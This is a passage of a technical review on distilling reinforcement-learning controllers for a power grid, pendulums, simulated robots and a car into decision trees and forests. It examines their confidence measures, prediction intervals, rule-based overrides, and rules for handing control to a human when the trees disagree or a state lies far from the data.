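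According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), this works only if the expert's errors are uncorrelated and the training data could have contained the test inputs. If the expert consistently chooses a harmful switch, the surrogate will learn to choose it too, and taking the top action will then make the results worse. The theory also scores each decision separately on a fixed set of inputs, whereas every action on a grid affects the states that follow. The theory therefore makes the surrogates' success plausible but does not guarantee it.

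Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report the obvious check, which is to run the teacher with its top action in every state. If the teacher also completed about 59 episodes that way, the tree would be easier to read than the teacher but no better at controlling the grid.

One of two other possible explanations is that copying helps a policy cope with unfamiliar conditions. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) found that averaging several neural copies trained on varied states can beat the original agent in unseen environments. The grid surrogates were also tested on new episodes, but the forest did no better than the single tree, so averaging can't be what helped.

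The other is that copies favour common actions. De Jong and colleagues' network chose rare actions even less often than the controllers it copied. They suggest this is useful because an action that is best in many grid states probably leads to a robust arrangement. When lines failed unexpectedly, their network completed 86.3% of days, compared with 81.8% for the simpler of its two teachers and 92.4% for the stronger one. The grid tree should favour common actions more strongly, since it has only 100 leaves and picks one of two actions in most of its decisions.

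### Would one action have been enough?

The paper's drawing of the tree shows the top three of its 18 levels. The largest leaf in it covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147, which rearranges substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves predict action 67, which rearranges substation 3. (The drawing may have cut off further splits below the large leaf, in which case the full tree could choose other actions in some of those states.)

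If the leaf is complete and the test states resemble the training samples, a policy that always took action 147 would match the teacher's top action in at least 67.9% of states, compared with 63.3% for the forest. This constant policy would make the same choice as the tree in 89.6% of states, and the tree matches the teacher in 78.3%. Even if the tree were right in all the remaining 10.4% and the constant policy always wrong there, the constant policy's agreement with the teacher would be 78.3 − 10.4 = 67.9%.

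Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report how long this policy would keep the grid running, and doing nothing is a poor substitute as a baseline. If action 147 sets substation 8 to a fixed arrangement, repeating it would change the grid once and then leave it alone, which could be much better than never changing it. If the tree and the forest both mostly did this, that would explain their nearly identical results. Testing the policy would be quick, since the tree's 100 episodes took only 24 minutes to run. If it completed close to 59 full runs, that would mean the study had found one good arrangement for this grid and the rest of the tree hardly mattered.

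The large leaf's confidence is probably modest. The teacher's samples included about 2,700 labels for action 147 and 1,540 for action 67, so action 147 received at most 64% of all labels. Even if all the labels for action 147 fell into the large leaf, its confidence would be at most 0.64/0.896, or about 0.71. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have blocked most decisions by a controller that outperformed its teacher.

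### An overload and a change of inputs

In one of three episodes that Dmitruka and Freivalds plotted, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. By default, Grid2Op disconnects a line after two time steps above its limit, or ten minutes here. It also disconnects a line immediately above a higher threshold, and its documentation uses twice the limit as an example. A brief rise to 120% of the limit therefore need not end the episode, and the survival figures count this episode as a success. On a real grid, such an overload would leave little margin if anything else went wrong.

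The tree's confidence might not have given any warning. The upper levels mostly test which busbar a piece of equipment is on. If the path to a leaf contains only such tests, the confidence is the same whether the busiest line is at 86% or 120%.

The teacher relied on different information from the surrogates. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input across states and measured how much each model's performance dropped. The loading of line 11 mattered most to the teacher, while the busbar position of one piece of equipment mattered most to both surrogates. The researchers see a benefit in the surrogates' reliance on connections, because operators also think in those terms, but warn that such rules may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

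The data collection may have encouraged the shift. Every training state had a line loaded above 85%, so loadings varied less than they would in normal operation. Busbar positions also reflect the controller's earlier actions. If the controller tends to repeat action 147 after rearranging substation 8, the new arrangement predicts the next label well even though it is not the reason for the action. A surrogate can then score well by predicting action 147 from the arrangement, without detecting the overload that the action was meant to relieve.

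De Jong and colleagues tested a more direct safeguard, in which the controller simulated each action before carrying it out. If the action would raise the highest line loading and push it above the limit, the controller did nothing. This increased the share of completed days from 96.3% to 98.9%. Unlike leaf confidence, the check responds to the current state of the lines, but it needs a reliable simulator.

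### Can anyone read the forest?

With some patience, an engineer can follow the tree's 199 nodes, whereas one decision by the forest can take thousands of threshold tests across 100 trees. The forest controlled the grid no better, so Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend the tree.

Where a forest performs better, one option is to compile it into a single tree. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest tree with the same output as the forest for every input. The forest's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and its output is constant within each box. Two thresholds on one variable and three on another, for example, give 3 × 4 = 12 boxes. The algorithm searches for the smallest tree that separates boxes with different outputs.

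A single tree equivalent to a forest can be much larger than the forest. Vidal and colleagues started with forests of ten trees, each tree at most three levels deep, with about 51 leaves per forest. The equivalent trees of minimum depth averaged 567 leaves, and 2,279 on a breast-cancer dataset. Many of the splits were in regions with no training examples. Removing them reduced the average to 33 leaves with almost no loss of accuracy, but the smaller tree may no longer match the forest everywhere.

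The problem is NP-hard, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The main tests used 7 to 17 variables. The grid has about 174, and a single threshold on each would create 2¹⁷⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵². The algorithm can skip most boxes, and a faster version does not require the tree to be the smallest, but neither has been shown to work on a forest close to this size.

Like pruning, compilation discards confidence, because the new tree reproduces only the forest's winning action. Anyone who wants the forest's confidence or the disagreement among its trees would have to keep the original forest as well.

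A less ambitious approach is to keep a forest but use fewer trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that this helps more than making each tree smaller. For a single tree, a computer can quickly check whether a given set of inputs is enough to guarantee the decision. For a forest, the same check is intractable in general, even if every tree is tiny, but it becomes tractable if the forest has only a few trees.

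Newer methods reach such small numbers by guaranteeing the same output only on the inputs that matter. In an example from *PINE* (2026), 30 trees were reduced to 11 when every decision had to be preserved, and to 4 when only decisions on realistic inputs did. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) can also exempt inputs on which the forest's top class has only a small lead. On a credit dataset, it needed 58 trees to match a forest of 100 very shallow trees on every input, but only 3 to match it on inputs where that lead was more than 0.1.

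That exemption would be risky for a forest trained on sampled actions. If the teacher's probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, then even in a perfect copy the top action leads the second by only 0.05, so the exemption would allow the compressed forest to choose a different action. The exempt states would be those where the teacher's top two probabilities were similar, and on a power grid some of those states may be close to a blackout.

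## Pendulums and simulated robots: surrogates for continuous actions

The grid controller picked from a list of 219 actions. A motor can apply any force within a range, so a network that controls a motor outputs a real number, such as a push of 1.37 to the right. Both the tree and its confidence therefore need new definitions.

### One fixed force per leaf

For numerical outputs, CART uses variance instead of Gini impurity. It chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the teacher's actions within each branch, and each leaf outputs the average action of its examples.

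Suppose a teacher balances a pole by applying a force of 20 times the pole's angle in radians. As the angle goes from 0 to 0.1, the teacher's force rises smoothly from 0 to 2, but a surrogate tree's leaf covering that range outputs a constant 1. The neighbouring leaf, for angles from −0.1 to 0, outputs −1. When the pole drifts from −0.001 to 0.001, the teacher's force changes by 0.04 and the tree's changes by 2. Adding leaves makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them, and halving the steps along all four cart-pole variables can take 16 times as many leaves.

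Leaf frequency no longer measures confidence. Except at the limits of its range, the teacher almost never outputs exactly the same number twice. In a leaf with 400 examples, each action therefore has a share of 1/400, however good the copy is. The rate of exact agreement is also close to zero, so researchers usually measure fidelity by the mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = average of ( f(s) − π(s) )²

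The simplest replacement for leaf confidence is the variance of the teacher's actions within the leaf. If the teacher applies a force of +3 in half of a leaf's states and −3 in the other half, the leaf outputs 0, a force the teacher never uses there. The variance of 9 is a sign of the problem. But a leaf with one example has zero variance, which is as misleading as the full confidence of a tiny pure leaf. The squared error between the leaf's output and the teacher's actions on new states that reach the leaf is more reliable. It also works when the leaf holds a formula instead of a constant.

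A prediction interval is easier to use because it is in units of force. In split conformal prediction, the engineer queries the teacher on n fresh states, sorts the surrogate's absolute errors from smallest to largest, and takes q to be the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If f(s) is the surrogate's prediction, the interval f(s) ± q contains the teacher's action with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 states and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error.

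That 90% is an average over all states, so the interval may fail often in one region and almost never in another. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) explains that no method can use finite data to guarantee coverage for every individual input while keeping the intervals reasonably short. But coverage can be guaranteed for each region. *LoBoost* (2026) uses the leaves of an existing tree ensemble as regions and finds a separate error threshold in each. An engineer could do the same with a surrogate's leaves, given at least 9 fresh states per leaf for a 90% interval or 99 for a 99% interval.

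The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and test states carries no information. Consecutive states in an episode break this assumption because they are nearly identical. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) avoids the problem by treating a whole run as one data point. It starts two controllers from the same random state and bounds the largest difference between their actions at any time.

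Changing the controller also breaks the assumption. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* for conformal bounds on a learned model of a system's physics. The bound comes from runs under one controller, and deploying another changes which states occur. To address this, they update the controller in stages and limit how much the error can grow at each stage. An interval calibrated on a teacher's runs has the same weakness once the surrogate replaces the teacher.

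### The pendulum tree

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a continuous controller into a tree with constant leaves. The task was InvertedPendulum, a version of cart-pole in which the controller can apply any force from −3 to 3. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the pole tilts more than 0.2095 radians (12°). The teacher, a network trained with TD3, scored the maximum of 1,000 in every evaluation episode. TD3 keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one.

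The tree received an extra input that Al-Tamari and Kadour call pole urgency:

urgency = angle + K × angular velocity

Suppose K is 0.2 and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging back to the left at 0.5 radians per second. Its urgency is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so a sensible controller already pushes left to slow the swing. A tree that tests angle and velocity separately needs a staircase of splits to approximate this diagonal boundary, but it needs only one split if urgency is an input.

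Al-Tamari and Kadour collected examples of recovery by adding random noise to the teacher's forces, which drove the pole close to failure, and recording how the teacher responded. They also emphasised the first moments of each episode. Adding noise serves much the same purpose as DAgger, although the states come from a disturbed teacher and may differ from those the tree reaches.

The finished tree had a maximum depth of 7, and therefore at most 128 leaves. It kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 episodes. Al-Tamari and Kadour list MSE, correlation and switching frequency among their measures but give no values for them.

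Their plots do show a clear difference in how the two controllers balance the pole. The teacher's force varies smoothly, while the tree's rapidly switches direction, which engineers call chattering. This is hard to avoid when each leaf outputs a constant force. If the upright position lies inside a leaf, the force stays the same as the pole moves, and the pole drifts until it enters another leaf. If the upright position lies on the border between leaves with opposite forces, the force reverses at every crossing.

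The reward is +1 per step however violently the force changes, so a tree can chatter and still get a perfect score. Chattering could wear out the motor and gears on a real machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the output with a low-pass filter, but a filter also delays the force, so the filtered tree would need its own closed-loop test.

### What 50 successes show

If a controller succeeds in a proportion p of episodes, it completes 50 independent episodes without failure with probability p⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% lower confidence bound:

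p = 0.05^(1/50) = 0.942

The runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. A lower bound of 99% on the success rate would require 299 episodes without a failure, and a bound of 99.9% would require 2,995. Running that many episodes in a simulator takes little compute.

The bound applies only to episodes that start and unfold like the test episodes. It is also too optimistic if the same 50 episodes helped to select the tree. Al-Tamari and Kadour used success over 50 episodes as their main measure during development, so computing the bound from new episodes would be safer.

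They go further and say the runs mathematically prove bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability. A system has this property if, for every limit B on the disturbances, there is a limit M on the response:

|disturbance| ≤ B at all times ⇒ |response| ≤ M at all times

The claim does not follow from the evidence. The definition covers every disturbance within the limit over an unlimited time, but the tests were 50 runs of 1,000 steps, with no disturbances reported. Al-Tamari and Kadour argue that the angle always stayed within the failure limit, but an episode counts as a success only if it does, so this just restates that all 50 runs succeeded. The pole also could not stay within that limit under every bounded disturbance, because the motor's force is limited and a strong enough push would overpower it. At most, the claim could hold for disturbances up to some stated size.

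The reported angles are also inconsistent. The pole is said to swing between about −0.5 and +0.5 radians, but the episode should end when the angle reaches 0.2095 radians. One of the figures must be wrong, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the swing as a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach, and support this with a two-peaked histogram of angles. A histogram doesn't record the order of the angles, so it can't show that trajectories converge to a loop.

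In principle, an engineer could prove that the tree keeps the pole near upright. The engineer would choose a small set of states around upright and show, from the equations of motion and the tree's thresholds, that every state in the set leads to another state in it, even under the worst disturbance of a given size. A pole that starts in the set would then stay there indefinitely, although it might still chatter.

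### ORCAID: slanted splits and linear leaves

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, put a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. In the example above, a leaf with the formula 20 × angle would copy the teacher exactly. Their splits are oblique, which means that each one tests a weighted sum of the variables:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ b

The pole-urgency test has this form, but ORCAID finds the weights itself.

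The procedure runs the teacher and groups the visited states into clusters. It then generates new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres, and records the teacher's action in each. This stops the most common states from dominating the fit, but it also means that an error measured on these samples would not be an average over the states visited in operation.

To score a split, the algorithm fits a separate linear regression on each side and averages the two errors in proportion to the number of states:

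split error = (N_left / N) × MSE_left + (N_right / N) × MSE_right

Trying every possible slanted split is impractical, so the search has three stages:

1. Compress the state variables into fewer dimensions with principal component analysis and rescale them.
2. Draw random sets of points, as many points as there are dimensions, and compute the plane through each set. Keep the plane with the lowest split error.
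3. If that error is still too high, refine the plane with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the improvements.

In two dimensions, for example, the points (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) define the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. (The paper's abstract counts the stages differently. It leaves out the compression and includes the removal of unneeded variables from the leaf formulas, which happens later.)

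Splitting stops when a leaf's error is low enough, the leaf has too few states, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The algorithm then tries to merge two neighbouring leaves by fitting one formula to both. As written, it accepts the merge if the combined error is below a threshold, if the error in each part is below that threshold, or if neither part's error rises by more than 5%. Because any one of these conditions is enough, a merge could hide a poor fit. With a threshold of 0.1, a region of 950 states with an error of 0.01 could absorb 50 states with an error of 1.0, because the average is only 0.06. Anyone using leaf error as a confidence measure should therefore recompute it in the original leaves.

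A DAgger loop around the whole procedure adds states where the surrogate and teacher differ strongly. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, the resulting surrogate can perform as well as the network with as few as two rules.

### Reward, error and size

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks. They trained three teachers per task with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, made three copies of each, and ran every copy for 1,000 episodes. They compared it against Cubist, RuleFit and ordinary CART trees with constant leaves. Cubist learns rules that use ordinary thresholds, and each rule has its own linear formula. RuleFit adds rules as yes-or-no inputs to a single linear model.

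Each cell gives the reward as a percentage of the teacher's, the test MSE multiplied by 1,000, and the model's size in coefficients and conditions. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 17, 24 | 99%, 20, 185 | 97%, 22, 49 | 82%, 36, 61 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 24, 59 | 93%, 37, 1,625 | 95%, 21, 250 | 60%, 104, 43 |
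| Lunar Lander | 90%, 71, 316 | 39%, 102, 4,099 | 88%, 64, 1,161 | 79%, 100, 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 15, 19 | 85%, 7, 848 | 82%, 8, 27 | 78%, 13, 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 12, 146 | 5%, 42, 4,147 | 69%, 12, 1,595 | 7%, 43, 94 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 80%, 3, 457 | 56%, 7, 3,328 | 81%, 2, 4,820 | 42%, 8, 212 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 59, 62 | 95%, 58, 2,384 | 101%, 36, 2,761 | 87%, 65, 109 |
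| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 89%, 51, 720 | 17%, 56, 4,238 | 86%, 46, 850 | 85%, 77, 287 |
| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 78%, 51, 3,215 | 47%, 72, 6,032 | 85%, 42, 7,500 | 46%, 81, 721 |

ORCAID's main advantage is that its models are small. They were smaller than Cubist's on all nine tasks and earned similar rewards on most. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also claim better fidelity, but Cubist had the lower error on seven tasks and tied on another. Their size measure exaggerates the gap with ordinary trees. A full tree of depth 2 on Mountain Car has three thresholds and four outputs but counts as 16, because the measure counts the whole path and every variable for each leaf. With a more natural count, most of the ordinary trees would still be much larger than ORCAID's models.

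Average error was a poor guide to reward. On Hopper, the ordinary tree's error was only slightly higher than ORCAID's and well below RuleFit's, yet it earned 17% of the teacher's reward, compared with 89% for ORCAID and 85% for RuleFit. On Inverted Pendulum, Cubist with a single rule, which is one linear formula, earned 101%. With two rules it copied the teacher more closely (an error of 12 instead of 17) but earned only 63%. A likely reason is that the two formulas can give different forces where they meet, so the force jumps where balancing the pole requires a smooth response.

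Constant leaves account for some of the ordinary trees' losses. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replaced the formulas in ORCAID's leaves with constants, its reward fell from 92% to 78% on Pendulum at depth 3 and from 90% to 83% on Swimmer at depth 2. They did not run this test on Hopper or the double pendulum, where ordinary trees failed badly.

In these experiments, ordinary trees of depth 7 averaged 72% of their teachers' reward on Inverted Pendulum, with a standard error of 11 points. Al-Tamari and Kadour's perfect tree may have done better because of pole urgency and the noisy training data, or by luck. Their 50 episodes measure how reliable that tree is, but measuring the method's reliability would require repeated training.

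An error measure that reflects consequences would be more useful. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) also divides the state space into regions with linear formulas, but adds new regions where the teacher's Q-values for the copy's actions are lowest. On continuous Lunar Lander, this copy reached a return of 154.8 with 56 regions, compared with the teacher's 161.8. Adding regions at random produced a copy that reached 160.8 with 152 regions. On a walking robot, the value-guided copy reached 226.0 with 117 regions and the random one 195.1 with 364, both well below the teacher's 313.0.

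A Q-value can also be low because no action would earn a high return, as when a pole is about to fall. If the Q-values are accurate, the advantage would be a better guide to where the copy needs improving, because it measures only the return lost through the copy's own action. Li, Yu and colleagues used the advantage to grow their trees.

### Overriding the teacher with mirrored rules

A surrogate can also help find the teacher's mistakes. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) developed a test for policies with discrete actions. They extracted rules from a policy, keeping those that matched it at least 90% of the time and applied in at least 1% of cases. They then transformed each rule by a symmetry of the task. In Pac-Man, for example, a rule against walking north into a wall becomes a rule against walking east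 into one. Finally, they forced the policy to obey the new rule. If this raises the reward significantly, the policy's own choices in those situations were worse than the rule's.

On the six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness in this way, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rule sets. Combining useful rules raised the average score on the original level from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while training the policy for twice as long did not help. On three of five driving tasks, however, random rules exposed more weaknesses than the transformed ones. An improvement therefore shows that the policy was weak, but not necessarily that it had failed to learn the symmetry.

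For ORCAID, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored a rule by reversing the sign of one or more weights in its condition. Whenever the state met the mirrored condition, they replaced the teacher's action with the output of the rule's linear formula. They left the formula unchanged, so the mirrored rule is not an exact reflection of the original. If the rule for a pole leaning right is force = 10 × angle + 0.5, the force at 0.1 radians is 1.5. A symmetrical controller would apply −1.5 at −0.1 radians, but the unchanged formula gives −0.5. The test is still valid because it measures the reward the override earns.

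They tried 25 mirrored rules or combinations at each model size, with 500 episodes for each override and 1,500 for the unmodified teacher. Their significance test allowed for comparing many overrides with one teacher. If no override helped, they moved on to a larger surrogate. The table shows the share of runs in which they found a significant improvement by mirroring one rule along one variable:

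| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 89% | 100% | – | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | 33% | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 50% | 17% | 83% | 67% |
| Reacher | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Swimmer | 100% | 89% | – | – |
| Hopper | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Half Cheetah | 100% | 38% | – | – |

The comparison left out Pendulum and Mountain Car because the teachers there were already optimal, and Cubist and RuleFit could be tested only on tasks with a single motor. ORCAID usually found weaknesses at least as often as ordinary trees, but Cubist and RuleFit matched or beat it on both tasks where they were tested. Cubist had more model sizes to try, which gave it more chances to do well. Some of the percentages also seem to be based on very few runs.

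The best ORCAID override raised the reward by 15% on Inverted Pendulum, 4.6% on the double pendulum and 2.9% on Half Cheetah. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Testing the chosen override on new episodes would give a fairer estimate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also did not compare their overrides with random ones, so it is unclear how much the surrogate's rules contributed.

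The surrogate did not need to copy the teacher closely to expose a weakness. On Hopper, an ORCAID model with a single split earned only 72% of the teacher's reward, yet its mirrored rules exposed a weakness in 67% of runs. A single split divides the state space into two parts, so the model locates the weakness only roughly.

Squared error and prediction intervals would not have revealed these weaknesses because, like leaf frequency, they only compare the surrogate with the teacher. No override helped on Reacher, which could mean that the teacher was sound or that the mirrored rules missed its mistakes.

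## A simulated car: a forest that hands over control when its trees disagree

An operator who can measure a surrogate's confidence still needs a rule for using that measure while the machine is running. *Vehicle lateral control using Machine Learning for automated vehicle guidance* (Fogla, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tried one such rule in a small experiment, which trained a random forest to steer a simulated car and let a person take over when its trees disagreed. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its rule is simple enough to show what forest disagreement detects and misses.

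### A lap with 100 trees

Fogla and colleagues had a PID controller drive a car around one track in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. A PID controller is a classical feedback controller that makes corrections based on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. They recorded the car's lidar distance readings and the controller's steering, then trained a forest of 100 trees to predict the steering from the distances. The PID controller still controlled the accelerator and brake.

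For a new set of distances x, the forest steers by ŝ, the average of its trees' predictions Tⱼ(x). Its disagreement is their standard deviation:

σ = √[ Σ (Tⱼ(x) − ŝ)² / 99 ]

The forest drove a full 7 km lap of a different track at a target speed of 60 miles per hour without crashing. A neural network trained on the same recordings completed less than a tenth of the lap. This comparison covers only one network on one track, so it is weak evidence about forests and networks in general.

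In a further run, a person took control whenever the coefficient of variation, σ/ŝ, was high. Fogla and colleagues saw high values in complicated situations missing from the recordings and on very different tracks. But they don't report the threshold, the number of takeovers or the number of crashes avoided, so readers can't tell how well the rule worked.

Dividing by ŝ was probably a mistake, because steering is close to zero on a straight road. If ŝ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, the coefficient is 2, even though all the trees steer almost straight ahead. On a bend with ŝ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, it is only 0.4, even though some trees turn much harder than others. With a threshold of 1, the forest would hand over control to the driver on the straight but keep it on the bend. Using σ alone would avoid this.

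The forest learned from recorded driving rather than from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its handover rule still applies to a distilled forest, because the rule needs only the predictions of the individual trees. Dmitruka and Freivalds could have added it to their 100-tree grid controller, but the controller's actions are switching operations, which have no standard deviation, so they would have needed another formula to measure disagreement.

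### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

Suppose 80 of a forest's 100 trees give the action "left" a probability of 1, and the other 20 give "right" a probability of 1. The forest's average probability for "left" is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if all 100 trees gave "left" a probability of 0.8. The surrogate's confidence is the same in both cases, but the trees disagree only in the first.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, separate the two cases with entropy, measured in bits:

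H(p) = − Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

They compute the entropy of the forest's average prediction, then subtract the average entropy of the individual trees. What remains is the disagreement:

disagreement = H(average of the trees' probabilities) − average of H(each tree's probabilities)

| | 80 trees sure of "left", 20 of "right" | All 100 trees at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest's probability for "left" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
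| Total entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Average entropy of a tree | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.72 bits | 0 |

Shaker and Hüllermeier call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. They call the trees' average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. The term "aleatoric" fits a distilled forest badly. If the teacher is deterministic and every tree gives an 80/20 split, the state probably lies in leaves that cross one of the teacher's boundaries, and deeper trees could remove that uncertainty too. An 80/20 split might correctly describe the teacher only when the labels are sampled from the teacher's probabilities, as they were for the power grid.

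The split also depends on how the forest was built. In fully grown trees every leaf is pure, so each tree has zero entropy and all the uncertainty counts as disagreement. Laplace smoothing, which Shaker and Hüllermeier apply to every leaf, has the opposite effect. Suppose the leaf in each of the 100 trees holds a single example, labeled "left" in 80 trees and "right" in 20. Smoothing gives each tree a probability of 2/3 for its own action, and the forest's average for "left" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Total entropy is then 0.97 bits, of which 0.92 lies within the trees and only 0.05 is disagreement. The trees have almost no data, yet the formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to randomness. A disagreement threshold chosen for one forest may therefore be useless for another.

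Their alternative measure avoids this problem by using the leaf counts directly, and it works even for a single tree. Let θ be the unknown probability of "left" in a leaf. The relative likelihood of θ says how well it explains the leaf's examples, on a scale where the best value scores 1. Each action then gets a degree of support:

support for "left" = max over θ of min( relative likelihood of θ, 2θ − 1 )

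support for "right" = max over θ of min( relative likelihood of θ, 1 − 2θ )

The smaller of the two is the uncertainty from lack of data, because it is high only if both actions remain plausible. One minus the larger is the uncertainty from a mixed leaf. The formulas give these values:

| Examples in the leaf | Lack of data | Mixed leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "left" | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 "left" | 0.00 | 0 |
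| 10 "left", 10 "right" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 "left", 1,000 "right" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested both measures by having forests of 50 trees decline the most uncertain cases. The more cases the forests declined, the more accurate they were on the rest. This held whether they ranked cases by uncertainty from lack of data or from randomness, and neither measure was consistently better. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the experiment did not test how the measures perform in unfamiliar states.

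For steering, variance takes the place of entropy. The total variance is the variance between the trees' predictions plus the average variance inside their leaves, and Fogla and colleagues' σ measures only the first part. Suppose a teacher samples its actions and passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If every leaf contains equal numbers of −0.5 and +0.5 steering values, every tree predicts 0, so σ = 0 and the forest drives straight at the obstacle.

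### Agreement where there are no data

The main weakness of forest disagreement appears outside the training data. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* that a tree's outermost leaves cover boxes that extend without limit beyond the data, so a state far away gets the same answer, with the same confidence, as the outermost training examples.

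Suppose a track is 15 metres wide and x is the car's distance from the right-hand edge. The driver steers left by 0.1 × (7.5 − x), which brings the car back to the middle. In the recordings x ranges from 5 to 10, so the strongest left turn is 0.25. If the car skids to x = 1, the driver would steer left by 0.65. But every tree puts this state in its outermost leaf, which covers everything below about 5.3 metres, and predicts between 0.23 and 0.25. The forest therefore turns far too gently, and the standard deviation of the trees' predictions is less than 0.01, which is too little disagreement to trigger a handover.

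*Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) measured this effect on a problem with two inputs. The variance between the trees of an ordinary random forest stayed low even in regions without training data. Extremely randomised trees, which choose their thresholds partly at random, were less overconfident.

Disagreement is better at catching unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. Suppose two lidar readings always rose and fell together in the recordings, so some trees relied on one and some on the other. If one sensor fails, the two groups of trees no longer receive the same information, and their predictions diverge. This may be why Fogla and colleagues saw high disagreement on very different tracks. Their settings probably weakened the effect, though, because every split could use any of the sensors, and many trees would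 have used the same one.

### Checking distance and density

An engineer can instead measure directly how far a state is from the training data. *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) developed such a check for maps made with random forests. It rescales the inputs, weights them by their importance to the model, and computes a dissimilarity index:

DI = distance to the nearest training example / average distance between training examples

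In the skidding example, the nearest recorded state is 4 metres away. If the recordings are spread evenly from 5 to 10 metres, pairs of them are 1.67 metres apart on average, so the index is 4/1.67 = 2.4. Inside the recorded range, the index is close to zero.

The threshold also comes from the training data. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) divides its training data into groups and computes each example's index from the nearest example in another group. The threshold is the largest of these values after excluding outliers. For a car, each group should contain one or more whole laps. If examples were grouped at random, near-copies from the same lap would fall into different groups and make the threshold tiny, so the car would hand over control on most new laps.

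A single odd training example can make a whole region look familiar, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts how many training examples lie within the threshold distance. Weighting the distance by feature importance can hide a new condition. If the recorded road was always dry, no tree tested for rain, so a wet road adds nothing to the distance. An unweighted distance would be safer for detecting unfamiliar conditions.

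Other methods build the check into the trees. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) measure how far a state lies from the centre of its leaf's examples, allowing for the spread and correlation of the inputs. Beyond a threshold, the tree gradually replaces the leaf's constant with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The same distance could trigger a handover. The leaves must be well filled, because with 20 inputs a leaf needs at least 21 examples for the distance to be computed without a correction.

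Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use Mondrian forests, whose trees split only within the range of the data. The farther a state lies outside that range, the more likely it is to branch off on its own, and the higher the predicted variance. On a dataset of 700,000 flight delays, the Mondrian forests' 90% prediction intervals contained the true delay 90% of the time, compared with 83% for an ordinary forest. However, Mondrian trees choose their splits without using the labels, so irrelevant inputs make the predictions worse.

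Dey and colleagues replace the constant in each box with a bell-shaped density that fades with distance. Far from all the data, the forest's probabilities return to the overall class frequencies, which for a surrogate are the frequencies of the teacher's actions. If the teacher drives straight in 95% of recorded states, the forest will assign a 95% probability to driving straight even far from any recorded state. An operator should therefore set the threshold on the density rather than on these probabilities.

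*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* takes a different approach.

The 2025 paper estimates confidence in a prediction from the errors on neighbouring training examples, calculating each error using only the trees that did not train on that example. This is a good local measure of fidelity within the training data, but it assumes that new states come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of the skidding car.

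### Reliability maps and switching between agents

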